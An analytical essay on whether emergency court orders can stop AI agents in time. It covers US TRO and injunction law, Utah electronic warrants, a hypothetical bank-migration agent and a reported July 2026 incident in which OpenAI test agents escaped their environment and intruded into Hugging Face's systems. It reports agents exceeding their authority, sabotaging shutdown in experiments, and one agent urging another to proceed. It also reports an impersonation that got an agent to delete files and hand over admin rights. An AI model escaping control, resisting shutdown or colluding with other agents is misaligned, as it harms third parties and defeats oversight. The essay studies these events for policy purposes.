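# Can Emergency Court Orders Keep Pace with AI Agents?

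## Emergency court orders and conflicting instructions to an AI

An emergency court order is a judge's order that forbids or requires an act until the case is decided. Some come within minutes of the request and others take months. These orders are relevant to controlling AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions without a person approving each one. Several people may claim the right to direct the same agent, and they may disagree. One proposal is to let a court settle the disagreement so that the AI does not have to. That works only if the court can rule before it is too late for the ruling to matter.

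In a hypothetical case, a bank is replacing its account system. At 8 p.m. on a Friday, it sets an AI agent to copy 240,000 customer accounts to the new system and delete each old record once the new one is in place. At 10,000 accounts an hour, the agent should finish at 8 p.m. on Saturday. During the night, a federal regulator learns that some of the copied accounts have lost their standing payments, and it orders the agent to stop. The bank tells the agent to disregard the order and finish, because customers on the old system cannot pay customers on the new one. The company that trained the model runs it on its own servers and could cut the bank off at any moment, but the company does not know whether the regulator has the power it claims.

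The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is the bank, which deploys it for a purpose. A correction order is an instruction to stop, change, restrict or resume an AI system, given by someone who claims authority over that system. The agent now has two correction orders that contradict each other. Stopping is not necessarily the safe choice, since a half-finished move may hurt more customers than a finished one with some errors.

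Governments and developers have already clashed in roughly this way. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed the government's grounds but complied. The public model returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter against the weakness the government had pointed to.

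### Why leave the conflict to a court

A developer could try to settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the people who give instructions. OpenAI's published specification for its models includes such a ranking, called a "chain of command". As *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) summarizes it, the model obeys the platform first, then the business that builds on the platform, then the user, and then any remaining guidelines. In the example, this puts the developer above the bank and the bank above its customers, but it doesn't include the regulator. The specification does tell models to comply with applicable law, but that doesn't resolve this conflict, because the bank maintains that the regulator's order has no legal force.

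The same difficulty limits a stronger proposal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey human laws, since lawless agents could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the core idea as a rule that an agent should refuse an illegal act even when the act would serve the people it works for. This rule works well when the act is plainly illegal, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do when it must respond immediately to an order whose legality opposing lawyers dispute.

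*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for relying on legal institutions. It points out that companies write most of the rules their models follow, with little public say, whereas legislatures and courts in a democracy answer to the public, at least in principle, and often have to give reasons. Law also has "meta-rules" for resolving conflicts between values, which the developers' documents largely lack. The paper warns that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could in time erode the rule of law. It makes an exception for grossly immoral laws, such as laws that support genocide, and regards legal compliance as a minimum. An agent that decided for itself whether to obey the regulator or the bank would be exercising something close to the discretion the paper warns against.

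Their subject is how to build legal rules and methods into AI systems, so concluding that an agent should wait for a judge requires further argument. That argument seems easier to make when the dispute is about who has authority over whom, which courts routinely decide. It is harder when the dispute is about a technical fact, such as whether the copied accounts are really faulty, because a judge may know less than the agent does.

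Experiments give another reason not to let the agent decide which orders to follow. Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Perez reviews, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that, to finish a task, some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Agents can also be too compliant. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The shutdown trials used contrived dilemmas, and in a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios the rate of resistance was only about 16%. Still, an agent that may favour finishing its task and cannot reliably tell a regulator from an impostor is poorly placed to choose between an order to stop and an order to finish. A court order at least goes into a public record, where someone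 can check that it exists.

Johnston (2023) goes furthest in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, arguing that codified law and legal systems should be the ultimate arbiter of acceptable behavior for both humans and machines. Johnston also concedes the common complaint that legal systems are slow to enforce and amend laws and to adjudicate cases.

The main doubt about the proposal is that the act may be over before a judge has read the papers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes up the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 point that a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that its user lacks the information to step in before the action is complete. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts for a similar reason that monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that operate at "unprecedented speed and scale". Perez argues that courts mostly act after an incident, depend on a claimant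 coming forward, and are weakest against a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop of any kind in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. That figure covers stops by companies and regulators as well as courts, so it shows how rarely anyone intervenes but is little evidence of how fast judges act.

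One response is to slow the agents down. Johnston suggests compulsory cooling-off periods for certain transactions so that humans can keep up with faster machines, and Kolt and colleagues think that holding AI systems to laws written for people could itself slow them down. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes another approach, which is to write the legal judgment in advance and apply it before each act. Whether either approach is necessary depends on how quickly existing courts can move, which depends in part on what they may order and what a party must show to get an order.

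### What a US court can order

Most of the cases with recorded hours are American, so the American tools come first here. Other countries have their own tools, some with duty judges.

The quickest is the temporary restraining order, or TRO: a short order that forbids or requires an act until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs it in the federal courts; Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026), in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, reprint the current text. Both sides often get a hearing even at this stage. But Rule 65(b) also allows an ex parte order, meaning one that a judge makes after hearing only the side that asks for it. The applicant who wants a TRO without notice to the other side has to supply two things:

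1. Specific facts, in a sworn statement or a verified complaint, which clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will follow before the other side can be heard.
2. A written certificate from the applicant's lawyer, setting out any efforts to give notice and the reasons why the court should not require it.

Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment or payment could not undo. *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the examples of a former employee about to publish a company's trade secrets and a neighbor about to cut down a rare old tree. In the bank's case, much would depend on whether the agent keeps the old records. Missed payments are mostly a matter of money, and the bank can refund them. If the agent kept the records, a judge could reasonably find the harm repairable and refuse the order. Because it deletes them as it goes, the regulator has a much better argument that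 the harm is irreparable. An agent's designers therefore affect the odds of emergency relief when they decide whether its actions can be reversed.

A judge who grants a TRO without notice must state the date and hour of issue, describe the injury, and explain why it is irreparable and why the other side had no notice. The recorded hour helps anyone who later measures how fast courts move. The order lasts as long as the judge sets, up to 14 days. The judge can extend it by the same length of time for good cause, and the restrained party can agree to a longer extension. The court must hold the next hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of nearly all its other business, and must dissolve the order if the applicant does not proceed at that hearing. The restrained party can ask the judge to lift or change the order before then, but it must give two days' notice, which is twice as long as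 the bank's entire migration, unless the court allows less.

Rule 65(c) also requires the applicant to give security, in an amount the judge thinks proper, to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt, so the regulator in the example could ask for a TRO without putting up money. The bank would have to give security if it wanted a TRO to stop the developer from cutting it off.

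A preliminary injunction is the longer-lasting order. It holds until the court decides the case, which may take months or years, and a judge can grant it only after the other side has had notice and a chance to argue. The court applies a four-part test, asking whether the applicant is likely to win the case, whether the applicant is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, how that harm compares with the harm the order would do to the other side, and whether the order serves the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 case about naval sonar exercises that might injure marine mammals, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. The Navy won because stopping the exercises would have harmed it more than allowing them would have harmed the other side.

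A temporary restraining order (TRO) is commonly followed by a preliminary injunction. Goldberg reports that when Washington and other states challenged the 2025 executive order on birthright citizenship, the judge issued a TRO two days after they asked for it and a preliminary injunction two weeks later. The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. Appeals from TROs are possible but less common.

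Bray (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that the main reason for a court to act before it knows who is right is to keep its own options open. If a party sells the disputed pet or ships the disputed painting abroad, the judge has nothing useful left to decide. On this view, the judge should look mostly at the harm from acting, the harm from not acting, and what the court is likely to learn as the case goes on. Predicting who will win matters less, which helps because judges who rule in a hurry on incomplete information run a high risk of error. The bank's agent is a hard case for this approach. Letting it run destroys 10,000 old records an hour, while halting it protects the remaining records but harms customers by stranding them on two systems. The judge cannot keep everything as it is, and might do better to let the agent continue copying but order it to stop deleting.

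The regulator in the example may not need a court's help. Perez notes that US agencies in almost every regulated field can issue stop orders that take effect without a judge's approval and that courts review only afterwards. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes, the ban applied immediately, though aircraft already in the air could complete their next planned landing. If the regulator has a similar power, its order binds the bank from the start, and the bank must go to court to escape it.

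The bank would then want a stay. Unlike an injunction, which tells a party what to do, a stay suspends an existing order or decision, often while an appeal is heard. Courts weigh much the same four considerations before granting one. Because this takes time, judges sometimes first grant an administrative stay, which lasts briefly while they consider whether to grant a longer one. An administrative stay formally decides nothing, but if a court suspended the regulator's order on Saturday morning just to consider it over the weekend, the agent would finish the migration that night, before the judges could decide on Monday whether to stop it.

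### Whom the order binds

An order against the bank does not automatically bind everyone who could stop the agent. Under Rule 65(d), an injunction or TRO binds only three groups of people, and only if they have actual notice of it: the parties; their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and others who act in concert with any of these.

The AI agent itself belongs to none of these groups. The word "agents" in the rule means people or firms that act for a party, and Kolt and colleagues observe that AI systems are not currently legal actors that can bear duties. The duty therefore falls on the bank and its staff, who must make the software stop. How the agent responds when it reads a copy of the order depends on its design.

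The developer's position is less clear. If the regulator sues only the bank, the developer is not a party, and naming it in the order would not make it one. In *Le Tourneau Co. of Georgia v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945), the Fifth Circuit said that people who are not parties, and whom an injunction does not affect in law, "cannot be brought within it by naming them in it". The developer might still fall into the third group if it knew of the order and kept running the model to help the bank defy it. But the parties could dispute whether merely leaving the service on counts as acting in concert, and that dispute could outlast the migration. The regulator would be wise to sue both companies at the outset.

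Rule 65(d) requires the order to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail the acts it restrains. Perez illustrates the risk of narrow terms with a case from 2010. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department imposed a six-month halt on deepwater drilling, and a district court enjoined it. The department withdrew the halt and issued a second one to the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but the court of appeals reversed because the injunction covered only the measure it named. By the same logic, an order that told the bank to switch off one agent might leave it free to finish the task with another. An order against moving or deleting accounts by any means would cover the second agent too.

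### The four intervals

People usually measure a court's speed by the time between the request and the ruling. In a dispute over an AI agent, that is only one of four intervals, and the agent may keep working during all of them.

Discovery time runs from the start of the disputed act until someone able to sue knows of it and knows whom to sue. Filing time runs from then until the request for an order. Ruling time runs from the request to the judge's first decision on it. Compliance time runs from the order until the act stops. Suppose that in the example the regulator does need a court, that the agent keeps working throughout, and that the judge is quick:

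| Interval | What happens | Clock | Accounts moved by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery time | Customers complain, and the regulator traces the fault to the bank's migration | 8 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 30,000 |
| Filing time | The bank refuses to stop; the regulator's lawyers find a witness, prepare a sworn statement and file | 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. | 90,000 |
| Ruling time | The judge reads the papers and grants a TRO | 5 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 130,000 |
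| Compliance time | The order reaches the bank, and its staff halt the agent | 9 a.m. to 10 a.m. | 140,000 |

A ruling four hours after filing, on a Saturday morning, would be fast, but even an immediate ruling would have saved only 40,000 of the 140,000 accounts. The other 100,000 moved while people were finding out, writing and passing on the order, and no reform of the judge's part would shorten those hours. An agent ten times as fast would have moved all the accounts by 10:24 p.m., before the regulator knew anything was wrong.

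The intervals also depend on who is seeking the order. If the developer cut off access at eleven, the bank's discovery time would be only minutes, because it would know almost immediately what had happened and whom to sue. If the regulator could see the agent's work from the start, its discovery time would also shrink, without any change in the law of injunctions.

All of this assumes that the agent carried on. An AI's interim default is what it does until a court rules, and the obvious alternative to carrying on is pausing. If the agent had paused when the regulator's order came at eleven, the bank would have been the one hurrying to court. Each hour of delay would have hurt the bank's customers, because the 30,000 on the new system and the 210,000 on the old one would have been unable to pay each other.

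## How fast agents act: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The example of the bank's agent and its 10,000 accounts an hour is hypothetical. In a real case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Dated reconstructions that both companies later published show that the agents needed only hours, while people needed days to find out what had happened.

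OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. As OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems. Nobody had told them to enter Hugging Face, and nobody approved their individual steps. They also ran with fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells. For that reason Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against using one unusual test to estimate how often agents will do this. The test is better evidence of how fast agents can act during an intrusion.

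### The recorded pace

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the logs, the first at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13. These figures come from the company's own summary, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Over those nearly 108 hours, the agents averaged about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

The pace was far from even. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day, from which the hourly rates follow:

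| Date | Recorded actions | Hours covered | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | 21.5 | 176 |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 24 | 47 |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 24 | 320 |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 24 | 162 |
| July 13 | 1,130 | 14.2 | 79 |

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, the busiest day, and stayed for about two and a half days. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

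July 11 was a Saturday. In San Francisco, where California later sued, July 11 UTC began at 5 p.m. on Friday, and the last recorded action came at 7:14 a.m. on Monday. If the daily counts follow UTC, as the recorded times do, about 12,700 of the actions, or 72%, fell between the end of business on Friday and the start of business on Monday. The agents had no apparent reason to prefer a weekend, but anyone who wanted a San Francisco judge to stop them would have had to reach one outside business hours for nearly the whole time they were inside Hugging Face.

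The figure of 163 actions an hour probably understates the agents' activity, because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. As a measure of harm, it is much too high. Most of the actions failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and the only customer content that the agents reached was five datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told readers that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A large number of failed commands would not by itself show irreparable harm, but the bank's agent deletes a customer's old record at each step.

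The rate describes the combined activity of many agents. METR, which studies the behavior of AI models, reviewed the incident independently and counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. People had first assumed there were one or two. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California also alleges about 700 attackers, but over the two and a half days that agents were inside Hugging Face.

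If 700 agents shared 17,600 actions, each took about 25 on average, which a person could manage in a morning. On those figures, the speed came mostly from the number of agents. An order that switched off one agent would therefore have changed almost nothing, which is again the problem of narrow terms. A court also can't treat the pace as fixed, because a company that wants to go ten times as fast may only need to run ten times as many agents.

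### When people found out

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion "earlier this week". It had cut off the agents' access on July 13, so it noticed them within about two and a half days of their entry. That was too late to prevent most of what they did. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had produced warnings during the attack, but nobody had connected them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

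By July 16, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, and it had notified law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible or which model the agents used. OpenAI did not know which model it was either. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had exposed any of OpenAI's data.

On July 19, OpenAI received an internal alert about unusual activity in its own systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and they contacted Hugging Face again on July 20. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and reported that its own investigation had turned up an OpenAI address. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging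 Face, but in OpenAI's more detailed account, each company held part of the evidence.

| Date | Event | Time since the first recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | First recorded action | 0 |
| July 11 | The agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 2 days |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off access; last recorded action | 4.5 days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible | 7 days |
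| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 11 days |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 12 days |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 83 days |
| November 16 | California sues | 130 days |

Hugging Face did not know whom to sue until July 20. Its discovery time was therefore about 11 days counting from the first recorded action, or nine counting from the entry into Hugging Face. The activity itself lasted four and a half days by the first count and two and a half by the second, so discovery took more than twice as long as the activity either way. Even if a judge had ruled as soon as Hugging Face could name a defendant, the order would have come about a week after the activity ended.

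Courts sometimes let a victim sue defendants it cannot yet name. California's complaint lists 100 unnamed defendants beside OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face might have been able to go to court this way on July 13, but it is unclear what an order would have achieved, since the one company able to shut the agents down did not know that they were its own.

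An earlier order could have been of some use. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on July 13, but they stayed active inside OpenAI's own systems until July 19. A court order to stop them on July 14, for example, would have spared OpenAI five more days of trouble. But nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to request one, and OpenAI didn't need a court order to stop the agents.

OpenAI might have caught the problem weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

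These early signals would not have helped a court, because the people who saw them worked for the company that a claimant would have had to sue. How soon an outsider learns of an incident depends on when the developer notices it and when it chooses to disclose it. In this case, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It may have been less forthcoming about other incidents. California alleges, Xinhua reports, that agents slipped out of OpenAI's control more than 80 times during tests, and that the company admitted this when investigators asked but had made only 27 of the incidents public. If that is right, the public had no way to know about more than 50 of the incidents.

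Filing time may be easier to shorten. Before an applicant can swear to the facts, somebody has to extract them from the logs. Hugging Face used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and says that this took hours instead of the usual days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines. It published the full timeline on July 27, though an applicant for emergency relief would not need one so complete.

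### How long it took to stop

Hugging Face could end the intrusion only by shutting the agents out, but OpenAI could shut down the agents themselves. Its response gives a rough idea of how long a willing company would take to comply with a court order. Soon after the July 19 alert, OpenAI stopped the test runs under way. In the first hours of July 20, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and later that day they blocked the test from running at all.

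Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23 OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main one. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. The last shutdown came ten days after the first alert, with no judge or opposing party to delay it.

During the ten days, OpenAI was also preserving evidence and working out which systems the agents had touched, so it would be unfair to count all of that time as delay. The most urgent steps came within a day. But the wording of an order would make a large difference, because OpenAI could stop the test in hours but needed most of a week, plus a correction, to stop using the model and everything derived from it.

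### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 126 days after the last recorded action. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the 31-page complaint claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

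Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he says are unlawful and to end the nuisance. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the violations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes the aim as forcing the company to change its business practices.

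OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and built a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. But Bonta's office complained, according to Stanciuc, that OpenAI answered the September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

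No judge had the case during the 126 days, so they don't measure how slowly courts move. California could have known whom to sue from July 21, when OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement. It then took 118 days to file, 71 before the subpoena and 47 between the subpoena and the suit. Bonta's office was building a case about a pattern of conduct over many months, and it didn't have the reason to hurry that a party has when an agent is still running. The accounts by Boone, Xinhua and EconoTimes mention no request for a TRO or a preliminary injunction.

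The suit could put an order in place before the next incident. If a judge had already ordered OpenAI to keep its test agents off other companies' systems, the state could go straight to enforcement when some of them got out, without starting a new case. That would shorten filing and ruling but not discovery, because someone would still have to notice the breach and trace it to OpenAI. In July, those two steps took up all of the discovery time.

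The Hugging Face case has a more basic limit as evidence about conflicting instructions, because nobody gave the agents rival correction orders. OpenAI, which was both developer and operator, wanted the agents stopped once it understood what was happening, as did Hugging Face. No government had ordered the agents to continue, and no customer needed the work finished. The case therefore shows how fast the agents and the people looking for them acted, but not whether a judge could have resolved a real dispute in the time available. Resolving one would presumably have taken longer than issuing an order that everyone wanted.

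The closest thing to a conflict was between the agents. OpenAI describes one that was considering whether to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, recognized the problem and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on their shared message board, with a six-minute deadline. Neither had any authority over the other, so this was not a correction order in the sense used here, but it suggests a difficulty for any plan in which an agent pauses until a court rules. The pause achieves little if the agent will accept permission to resume from whoever offers it first, and a six-minute deadline leaves very little time to find a lawyer.

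### Shorter and longer incidents

Some recorded incidents ended much sooner. On May 10, 2026, researchers at the security company Sysdig observed an intrusion in which an AI agent appeared to direct everything after the initial break-in. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that a database was stolen less than an hour after the break-in. The figure is best treated as approximate because it comes from a secondhand account on a security blog. If it is roughly right, the agent did the irreversible damage before most victims would have finished checking whether the alarm was real. A judge can forbid a thief to use or publish stolen data, but cannot be sure that every copy is gone.

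Software could do lasting harm within an hour long before AI agents existed. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes when a fault in its automated system sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm owned the system, was losing its own money, and needed nobody's permission to switch it off, but still took that long to do so. Better court procedures would not have helped, because the whole delay came from finding the fault and stopping it.

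Agents can also keep working for days without anyone stepping in. The July agents reached the internet on July 8, and OpenAI began to stop them on July 19, eleven days later. An earlier group had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services on June 26 and used it until the service failed eight days later, on July 4. Both figures cover many agents in separate test runs that passed notes to one another, so they do not measure how long any single agent worked. The group is the more useful unit for a court, because the harm continues as long as any of its agents is still running.

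Agents do not always act this fast. California also alleges, EconoTimes reports, that OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site, during May and June. That is nearly the same number of actions as in the Hugging Face intrusion, but at a rate of about 12 an hour instead of 163. If the site's owners had noticed in the first week, had known whom to sue, and had waited two days for a TRO, as the states did in the birthright citizenship case, the agents would have made about 560 more edits during the wait, or about 3% of the eventual total. Wikis usually keep earlier versions of their pages, so the owners could probably have undone most of those edits.

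## Orders made in minutes without the other side: Utah warrants and Microsoft v. Does

If a judge could rule within three minutes of a request, ruling time would hardly matter, even against AI agents. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, working at their average pace, would have taken about eight more actions in that time. In the hypothetical migration, the bank's agent would have moved 500 more accounts, compared with 40,000 during the four hours the judge took. Utah judges decide police requests for search warrants about this quickly thousands of times a year.

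### How Utah's system works

A search warrant is a judge's permission to search a place or seize evidence. Utah put its warrants online because evidence was disappearing while officers looked for a judge. For example, a drunk driver's body steadily breaks down the alcohol that a blood test would detect. As de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley explain in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), the state's supreme court had excused a search without a warrant for this reason, and probably would not have if getting a warrant in person had been easier. The state launched its "e-Warrants" system in 2008, and by 2018 more than 40 states had similar systems.

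The officer starts from a template containing the standard language, such as the one for a blood test, and adds the facts, a summary of their experience (known as the "hero statement"), and the people, places or items to search. In some districts a prosecutor usually checks the draft. When the officer submits it, the system alerts the on-call judge by email, pager or text message. The judge opens the document and either denies the request, giving a reason, or approves a warrant that the software has mostly written already. The person whose home or phone the officer wants to search takes no part and almost never knows about the request.

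A judge is always on duty, in shifts that last a week, two weeks or a month, depending on the district. Usually one judge is on call and others serve as backup. The judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, so search warrants compete with other urgent work. In Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), a podcast interview with the researchers who did the study, Thorley contrasts this with the older method, in which an officer might turn up on a judge's doorstep at 2 a.m. with a piece of paper.

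The legal question is also narrow. The officer must show probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. When researchers asked 124 judges in 2016 how certain they had to be, the average answer was about 50%.

These arrangements save time before the request reaches the judge. In the bank example, the regulator's lawyers needed six hours to find a witness and file. A Utah officer seeking a warrant is the witness, and the template supplies most of the document.

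### How fast the judges decide

De Figueiredo, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, and his two co-authors obtained records of 33,465 warrant applications, which more than 3,200 officers submitted to 119 judges between March 28, 2017 and January 29, 2020. For each application, the system logged to the second when the officer submitted it, when the judge first opened it and decided, and when the officer served the warrant. The researchers believe that no other state records when the judge opens an application. Without that record, nobody can separate the time a judge spent reading a request from the time it waited in a queue.

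The times below run from opening to decision, in minutes and seconds:

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Fastest three-quarters took at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Half of all reviews took 183 seconds or less, and 11% (3,684) took no more than a minute. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. Simple cases do not explain the speed, because the median approval time rises by only 21 seconds, to 3 minutes 11 seconds, without the drunk-driving warrants, which are short and nearly identical.

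Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge can stop reading after finding a gap that requires denial. The authors think that judges open an application expecting to approve it, finish quickly if it looks normal, and slow down only if something seems wrong.

The wait for an order also includes the time before a judge opens the request. The system logs this interval, but the study gives no figure for it. The best clue is the Salt Lake Tribune's *Getting a warrant should be harder than it is* (2018), which counted about 8,400 electronic warrants in 12 months. Judges granted more than half in under ten minutes, but only about two dozen (0.3%) in under a minute, far below the 11% in the later study. The most likely explanation is that the newspaper's figures start when the officer submitted the request, since de Figueiredo and colleagues note that the available records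 include opening times only from March 28, 2017. If so, a typical Utah officer had a warrant within ten minutes of asking and spent most of that time waiting for the judge to open the file.

### How closely the judges read

If judges read what they sign, longer applications should take longer to review. Among the approved warrants in the study, the correlation between word count and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With controls for the type of warrant, the judge and the time of day, every 600 extra words added about a minute. But the average adult reads about 238 words of nonfiction a minute and would need about two and a half minutes for 600, so even this result suggests that judges skim the additional text.

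An average reader would need about four minutes to read the median approved application, which has 979 words, but the median approval took less than three. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. This may be a little harsh. When they counted only the facts, the median fell to 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read. A judge who knows the template could skip to the facts in a typical application and read all of them in the recorded time.

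That defense doesn't cover the fastest approvals. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime search in which the police could enter without knocking. The application contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve an application in which the officer had apparently filled in the wrong boxes. The resulting warrant named no person or address, and authorized the police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The mistake was probably harmless, but as written the warrant covered anyone's phone that fitted the description. A judge hurrying to issue an order about an AI agent could similarly copy an applicant's vague description of the agent or of what it must stop doing.

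The study does not establish how long a proper review should take or how many of the applications deserved approval. Officers learn what judges want, so a high approval rate may partly reflect good applications. Judges interviewed for the study disagreed about whether three minutes is enough. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a journal that recommends new legal scholarship, accepts these limits but finds the study's concerns persuasive, and thinks other states probably have similar problems. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that the weak link between review time and length suggests "a perfunctory reading", but stressed that he did not intend the study as an attack on judges.

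The Utah judiciary rejects the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the methods almost a year before publication, and that the authors chose not to make the corrections it suggested. According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

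Much of this apparent disagreement arises because three minutes is a median and 12 minutes is an average. A few applications that a judge opened and then left for hours will raise the average without moving the median. The study's average is almost 23 minutes, or nine without the 17 applications that stayed open for more than 60 hours. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) found the same pattern in earlier data, with an average of about eight minutes even though judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three. The median is the better guide to how long a typical review takes.

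The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the statement KSL quotes does not identify the errors. During the research, some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and others worried that logging back in restarted the clock. That is one possible source of error, since it would make slow reviews look fast. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that a restarted clock would probably leave no trace in the records they had.

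### What more time would and would not fix

Some groups that saw the Utah figures wanted to slow the judges down. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported a proposal to make judges explain in writing why they approved each warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that a compulsory minimum review time would help, since the officer would wait longer but the judge might read no more than before. They prefer random audits, in which other judges check a sample of decisions.

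A judge who grants a TRO without notice must give written reasons, so the decision probably can't be made in three minutes, even with software like Utah's. Writing the reasons also encourages the judge to look for the weak point in the application, which seems worth a delay of perhaps half an hour in all but the fastest cases.

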